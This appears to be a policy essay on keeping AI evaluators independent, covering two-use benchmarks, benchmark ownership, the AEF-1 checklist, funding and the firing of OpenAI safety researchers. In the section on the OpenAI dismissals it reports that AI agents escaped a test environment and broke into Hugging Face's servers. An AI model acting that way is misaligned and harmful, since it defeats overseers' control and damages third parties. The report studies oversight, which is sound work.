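It is hard to stop staff from passing on know-how once they have learned it, so an organisation may prefer to avoid projects that teach skills it doesn't want to spread. For example, it could decline to build benchmarks that would mainly be used for training AI models.

Epoch AI's main criterion for a benchmark is whether it will improve the public's understanding of where AI is heading. This criterion is hard to apply when a product has two uses. Epoch AI's published client list includes a "FrontierMath: Open Problems Verifier" for OpenAI in 2026. A program that checks solutions to unsolved problems can show the public when AI has solved one. A developer could also use such a program to grade a model's attempts during training, though there is no public evidence that OpenAI does.

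The size of an order may be a better clue to what a client wants. If a model solves about half the tasks in a benchmark, the standard error of its score is:

| Number of tasks | Standard error in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 300 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 |

A client who orders 10,000 tasks probably wants to train a model on them, because few people need to know whether a model can solve 50% or 51% of a set. A demand for exclusive access is another warning sign, because a benchmark for the public doesn't need it.

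Refusing projects can make forecasts worse. The abilities that companies most want to train, such as writing software and doing AI research, are also among the most important to measure. If every cautious evaluator refused to test these abilities, forecasters would have to rely on the companies' own figures. A small private test, with a grader that stays on the evaluator's computers, keeps most of the forecasting value and gives developers less to train on.

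The staff would still learn how to write tasks and graders. A rejected client could also go to a company like Mechanize. Employees who wanted to do the work might leave to do it elsewhere, as engineers did when Seagate decided not to sell its new disk drive.

### Who owns a benchmark

OpenAI owned the FrontierMath problems it had commissioned. Epoch AI has since promised to keep ownership of future benchmarks and give AI companies equal access, either by publishing the benchmarks or by letting any company pay for access. It has also promised to tell everyone who contributes problems who is paying for them.

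A benchmark's owner can forbid customers to train on it and sue those who do. Giving all developers equal access prevents any one of them from gaining an edge, but it may speed up AI more than an exclusive deal would, because more companies can learn from the benchmark.

Holdout sets help evaluators detect contamination, but making them larger helps only modestly. In the FrontierMath example, holding out 150 of the 300 problems instead of 50 would reduce the gap in scores needed for clear evidence from about 13 percentage points to 10. The owner would do better to withhold all the answers, which would not make the scores less accurate as long as the owner does the scoring. If the evaluator ran the test on the developer's servers, the developer could still see the questions and build similar ones.

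### Standards for independence

In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist for independent evaluations of AI, according to Transluce's *Governance*. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models, founded and chairs the forum. Under AEF-1, a company must not control its evaluator organisationally or financially, and the evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest. METR included the checklist in its first Frontier Risk Report.

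The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman thinks the standard is full of loopholes. One item on the checklist is whether any evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the company or its direct competitors. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points out that this misses people who have just left the company or hope to join it. One member of METR's team was discussing a job with Anthropic during the 2026 assessment, yet METR could correctly answer "No". Another METR researcher had recently left OpenAI before working on a report that covered it. The scientific journal PNAS, by contrast, treats competing interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

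METR included the job talks in its own list of disclosures, so it was more open than the checklist item required. The PNAS rule would also require only disclosure. If evaluators excluded everyone with a recent tie to an AI company, they would lose many of the people who best understand how these companies work.

When an evaluator joins a company they have studied, the prospect of the job may have biased their findings about it. They could also bring other companies' secrets with them. An evaluator who has studied only Anthropic and then joins it brings few secrets that Anthropic doesn't already have, but one who has also studied OpenAI could give Anthropic a competitor's secrets. An evaluator's conflict-of-interest form should therefore ask which other companies' confidential material they have seen.

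Investment by competitors raises a similar problem. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, became one of OpenAI's embedded assessors in November 2026. Anthropic had invested in it in 2025. Bak-Coleman notes that AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not rule out control by a competitor. There is no public evidence that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

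AVERI, a research institute that promotes AI auditing, proposes four levels of assurance so that readers can tell how much an audit establishes. The lowest involves an audit of limited length, while the highest requires continuous checks that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. Higher levels need deeper access to non-public information, which would make the auditors' conclusions more reliable but also give them more secrets that could leak.

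### Funders, payment and future access

Epoch AI names everyone who gives it at least $70,000. Its list includes $200,000 from Leopold Aschenbrenner in January 2025 for a pilot of a new benchmark. In a footnote to *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI discloses that Nat Friedman, who later invested in Mechanize, paid for the FrontierMath pilot. Disclosure lets readers ask who might profit from a project, though it didn't prevent any knowledge from spreading. A donor's name doesn't reveal what the donor owns, and Bak-Coleman criticises AEF-1 for not requiring evaluators to disclose their donors' stakes in AI companies.

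Epoch AI also invests some of its own money in AI and semiconductor stocks, as part of a diversified portfolio. It reasons that any gains would give it more money when its work matters most. The investments give it a small financial interest in the success of the industry it measures. Anthropic sets a stricter condition for its own evaluators, who shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

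Evaluators also disagree about whether to accept payment from AI companies. METR refuses it, while Epoch AI charges at least as much as industry consultants so that it doesn't subsidise its clients. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter allows payment as long as it doesn't depend on the findings and the evaluator has no other significant business with the company. UK AISI is part of the British government, so it doesn't need fees from AI companies, though ministers can change its priorities.

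Refusing payment doesn't make an evaluator fully independent, because access is also valuable. An evaluator that publishes harsh findings may be denied access in future, and Bak-Coleman argues that AEF-1 can't prevent this risk from influencing the evaluator's work. One remedy is to have someone other than the AI company choose the evaluators. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund them. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* instead suggests that AI companies pay into a common fund. This would make it harder for one company to punish an evaluator by withholding money, but the company could still refuse access unless a law or contract required the company to grant it.

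These proposals would protect dissenting evaluators better than a disclosure form can. However, a single accrediting body could also exclude evaluators with unusual views. It would need to judge their competence and conduct without requiring them to agree about AI risk. The forum's letter is encouraging because its signatories include both Geoffrey Hinton, who fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Arvind Narayanan, who is skeptical of such predictions.

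### The OpenAI dismissals

Secrecy rules can discourage dissent even when they don't cover opinions. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact for the investigation, and Mikita Balesni had also worked on it. Jasmine Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

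OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). The company denies that it dismissed them over safety concerns or for speaking out. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of misconduct but did not link it to METR or the Hugging Face investigation.

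Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He replied, "Talking to METR was my job." Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their joint letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was still developing its policies as the work went on, and that Korbak tried to follow the policies as they stood at the time.

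The other two give different explanations. Balesni had been working with people at other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, asked IT to remove it, and later opened a sensitive message by accident, which she reported within minutes. All three deny leaking information to the press about OpenAI's new Astra model.

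Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, and the three have an obvious reason to present their conduct favourably. The explanations differ enough that the company may have had more than one motive. Whether clear rules existed when Korbak was talking to METR is disputed, but this would be fairly easy to check. OpenAI could publish the rules that applied at the time, with their dates, without revealing what anyone had told METR.

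The three also say that the dismissals have made their former colleagues afraid to speak. They offer no measurement of this, but even justified dismissals could make employees more cautious. Someone who sees METR's main contact lose his job may answer METR's next question more briefly or send it to a lawyer first, which would leave METR with worse evidence.

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, published two weeks earlier, calls for evaluators to be protected from retaliation but does not ask for the same protection for employees who talk to them. It also asks companies to allow candid one-to-one conversations between evaluators and staff, but staff are unlikely to remain candid if only the evaluators are protected.

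Before working at OpenAI, Balesni helped to found Apollo Research and Wang led a team at the British institute. Such moves can help evaluators, since a former colleague inside an AI company knows which questions matter and why outsiders need the answers. Critics might see the moves as a loss to independent evaluation.

An AI forecasting organisation could have the same kind of dispute with its own staff. Some of METR's confidentiality rules are easy to break by accident. If every slip were grounds for dismissal, a manager could use one to get rid of an awkward skeptic. A skeptic dismissed for a serious breach could also plausibly claim to have been censored.

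An organisation should write its rules before a project starts and name someone who can quickly approve what staff want to share. That person should keep a record of each approval. The organisation should correct small mistakes that staff report themselves, and dismiss people only for serious or repeated breaches. Anyone dismissed should receive the reasons in writing and be able to appeal to someone outside their chain of management. The organisation can do all of this without making secret information public.

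### Matching rules to knowledge

Confidential facts are the easiest kind of knowledge to protect, while only turning down projects does much to limit the craft that staff acquire.

| Design | Knowledge it protects | Dissent it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing by default | None from developers, but it removes insiders' head start on data and findings | Outside critics of any view can check the work |
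| Tiered access | Confidential company facts | Only people with full access can challenge how colleagues read the evidence |
| Outside panels | Confidential facts, and most craft and strategic knowledge | Skeptics about speed or risk can challenge whatever the sanitised material covers |
| Turning down training projects | Craft that staff would have gained from those projects | Staff can hold any view, though those who favour faster AI may object to the refusals |
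| Benchmark ownership and holdouts | Unpublished questions and answers | Staff and contributors of any view, since the terms don't depend on beliefs |
| Disclosure of funders and conflicts | None | Readers can see whether evaluators who agree also share interests |
| Penalties for mishandling information | Confidential facts | Internal critics, but only if the rules are clear and the penalties proportionate |
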